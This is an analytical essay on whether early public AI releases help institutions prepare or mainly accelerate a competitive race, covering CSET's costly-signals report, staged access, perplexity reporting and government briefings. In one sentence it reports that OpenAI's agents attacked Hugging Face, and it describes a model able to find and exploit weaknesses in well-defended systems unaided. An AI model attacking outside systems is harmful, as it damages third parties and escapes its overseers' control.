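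The early harms were mostly small and reversible. Pupils handed in dishonest essays, and New York's schools blocked the site, then unblocked it four months later. If institutions had first encountered a capable chatbot in September 2026, OpenAI's newest model would have been GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that model could, given suitable tools, discover new weaknesses in many well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. The bankers and officials who had to think about such a model had at least had almost four years to get used to capable chatbots.

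The best-known criticism is that ChatGPT also made the dangerous systems arrive sooner. It appears in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report on costly signals from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Costly signals are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it breaks its word, and one of the report's case studies is the release of large language models. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

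CSET's report praises the detailed safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-4, but argues that ChatGPT's launch had overshadowed it. OpenAI presumably saw no need for such thorough testing before ChatGPT, since customers were already using GPT-3.5. The same reasoning led Altman to misjudge the launch. Yet the launch created a sense of urgency at large technology companies. Competitors tried to speed up or bypass their internal safety and ethics reviews, and Google set up a fast-track "green lane" for products. The report compares this to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which held back Claude until another company had released something similar.

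Defenders of the launch can reply that a quicker review is not necessarily a worse one. The evidence shows that companies hurried, but not that they released a harmful product as a result. Defenders can also argue that the race would have started anyway, because several companies had conversational models. That is plausible in the long run, but in late 2022 both Google and Anthropic were holding theirs back, and nobody knows how much longer they would have waited if OpenAI had done the same.

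OpenAI would find it harder to reply that its competitors' haste is not its problem, because in February 2023 it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might lead it to change its deployment plans. A year later, Altman told Fridman that competition could lead to an arms race if companies weren't careful, and that this made him nervous.

Suppose an early release gives institutions notice *a* months sooner than they would otherwise have had it, but the competition it sets off brings dangerous systems forward by *b* months. An institution that needed the notice gains *a* − *b* months to prepare. If *a* is 24 and *b* is 9, a school or ministry gains 15 months, while a researcher who already knew what was coming loses nine. Nobody has good estimates of either number, but this trade-off explains why well-informed people can disagree about the same launch. People will tend to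 favour early release if they think the slowest part of preparing is getting governments to act, and to oppose it if they think the slowest part is the technical work of making AI safe.

It is also hard to warn institutions without speeding up competitors, because both respond to the same public attention. Headteachers and Google's executives all noticed ChatGPT because it was popular. A quieter launch would have put less pressure on competitors, but it would also have given institutions less warning. Anthropic avoided adding to the rush by holding Claude back, but this gave schools no warning of what was coming.

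Early warning helps only if people act on it, and OpenAI's own recent statements on this are gloomy. In a warning OpenAI published in September 2026, its chief scientist expected further capability jumps "of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few years and was concerned that no one was prepared for continued rapid progress. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman says it would be "very bad" if the world and AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. These statements suggest that institutions did much less with those four years than advocates of early release had promised. They don't refute the early-warning claim, since a world without ChatGPT might have been even less prepared.

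The steps may not stay small, either. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman spoke in October of "a new era" of faster improvement between successive models. If d grows, so does the limit on surprise, d / λ, even if the public follows the news as closely as before.

### Ways to narrow the gap

The most direct remedy is to give everybody something closer to the best model. OpenAI favours this in principle but has a long way to go. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "access matters", and described the bigger task as turning frontier capability into tools people can actually use. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense".

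Part of that gap is habit, so a lower price would not fully close it. Most paying subscribers did not use reasoning models until the software began choosing the model for them. To avoid being surprised by the best model, people need to have seen it work on something they care about, but they don't need unlimited use of it. A few free sessions a month, switched on by default, might prevent most of the surprise at a small part of the cost of unlimited access.

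Wider access also spreads misuse, since a criminal can open a free account as easily as a teacher can. Altman accepts much of this risk. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, he told POLITICO in October 2026 that he would not agree to restrict access to AI even in exchange for a guarantee against large-scale hacking, fraud and other abuse. He expects the benefits to be orders of magnitude larger than the harms, although he called catastrophic risks unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's 2025 statement for favouring the release of models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

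A developer can also release only some of a model's abilities, letting the public use its writing and reasoning while blocking its help with hacking. This reduces both misuse and surprise in most of ordinary life. But it also hides the abilities that banks and governments most need to know about, so they have to find out about them another way.

Staged access is the usual compromise. OpenAI said in its 2025 statement that it might limit risky models to trusted users, and governments have begun to ask for something similar. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. Staging gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. But the general public can't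 use a model in its restricted stage, so, as with the second and third models in the example, capability rises while public experience stays the same. The longer the restricted stage lasts, the more the full release will surprise people, unless news reaches them in the meantime.

Public demonstrations could spread that news. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that the choice includes how to reveal an AI capability and through which channels, as well as whether to reveal it. A demonstration on television reaches people who would never open an account, and each viewer knows that others are watching. But viewers can't test the model themselves, and a company that picks its own examples has an incentive to pick flattering ones. A demonstration would be more believable if independent testers chose the tasks on the day and showed the failures too.

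OpenAI has promised to publish one measure of progress separately from its products. The Free Press Journal reports that the company will disclose how its models' *perplexity* changes over time, and regards this as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity normally measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

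(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a probability of one fifth has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Experts could use a series of perplexity scores to see an advance before any launch. But a headteacher couldn't tell from a lower score whether the next model would write a better history essay, so somebody would have to work out what the scores mean for tasks like that.

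Briefing governments before a release is faster and reaches the people with the most to lose, as the Treasury's warning to the banks about Claude Mythos Preview did. But outsiders can't easily check what officials learn or how they decide. The July article on OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, which CSET summarises, was about this problem. Briefings tied to a release also miss whatever happens before it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Toner argued in Fortune that oversight must also cover the advanced systems companies use internally, according to CSET's *AI governance* page. In the formula, the "current model" should be the strongest one anybody is running, whether or not its developer has released it.

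### Whether people would stop noticing

All these remedies assume that less surprise is better, but if the steps become small enough, people may stop reacting to them at all. OpenAI described something like this in its 2025 article on AI progress. People had talked for decades about a computer passing the Turing test, in which it has to be mistaken for a human in conversation, and OpenAI found it a little strange "how much daily life just kept going" after that happened.

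Suppose a school reconsiders its rules only when a new model surprises it by at least 5. If all four models in the example are open to everyone, the surprises are 4, 4 and 2, so the school does nothing and its rules end up ten points out of date. If only the first and last models are open, the single surprise of 10 forces it to act. Perfectly smooth progress would prevent both the shock and the adaptation, even though the purpose of releasing AI in small steps was to allow time to adapt.

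Nobody seems to have measured whether steady exposure makes institutions less alert, so it is unclear how serious this is in practice. Mythos alarmed American officials after more than three years of frequent releases, so familiarity had not made them indifferent to a threat to the banks. Schools and offices face many minor improvements rather than one dramatic threat, and they seem more likely to miss the accumulated change. They could guard against this by comparing the newest model with the one they had in mind when they last wrote their rules. The same school would then notice a gap of 8 when the third model came out. Making the comparison on a fixed date each year would work even if no launch made the news.
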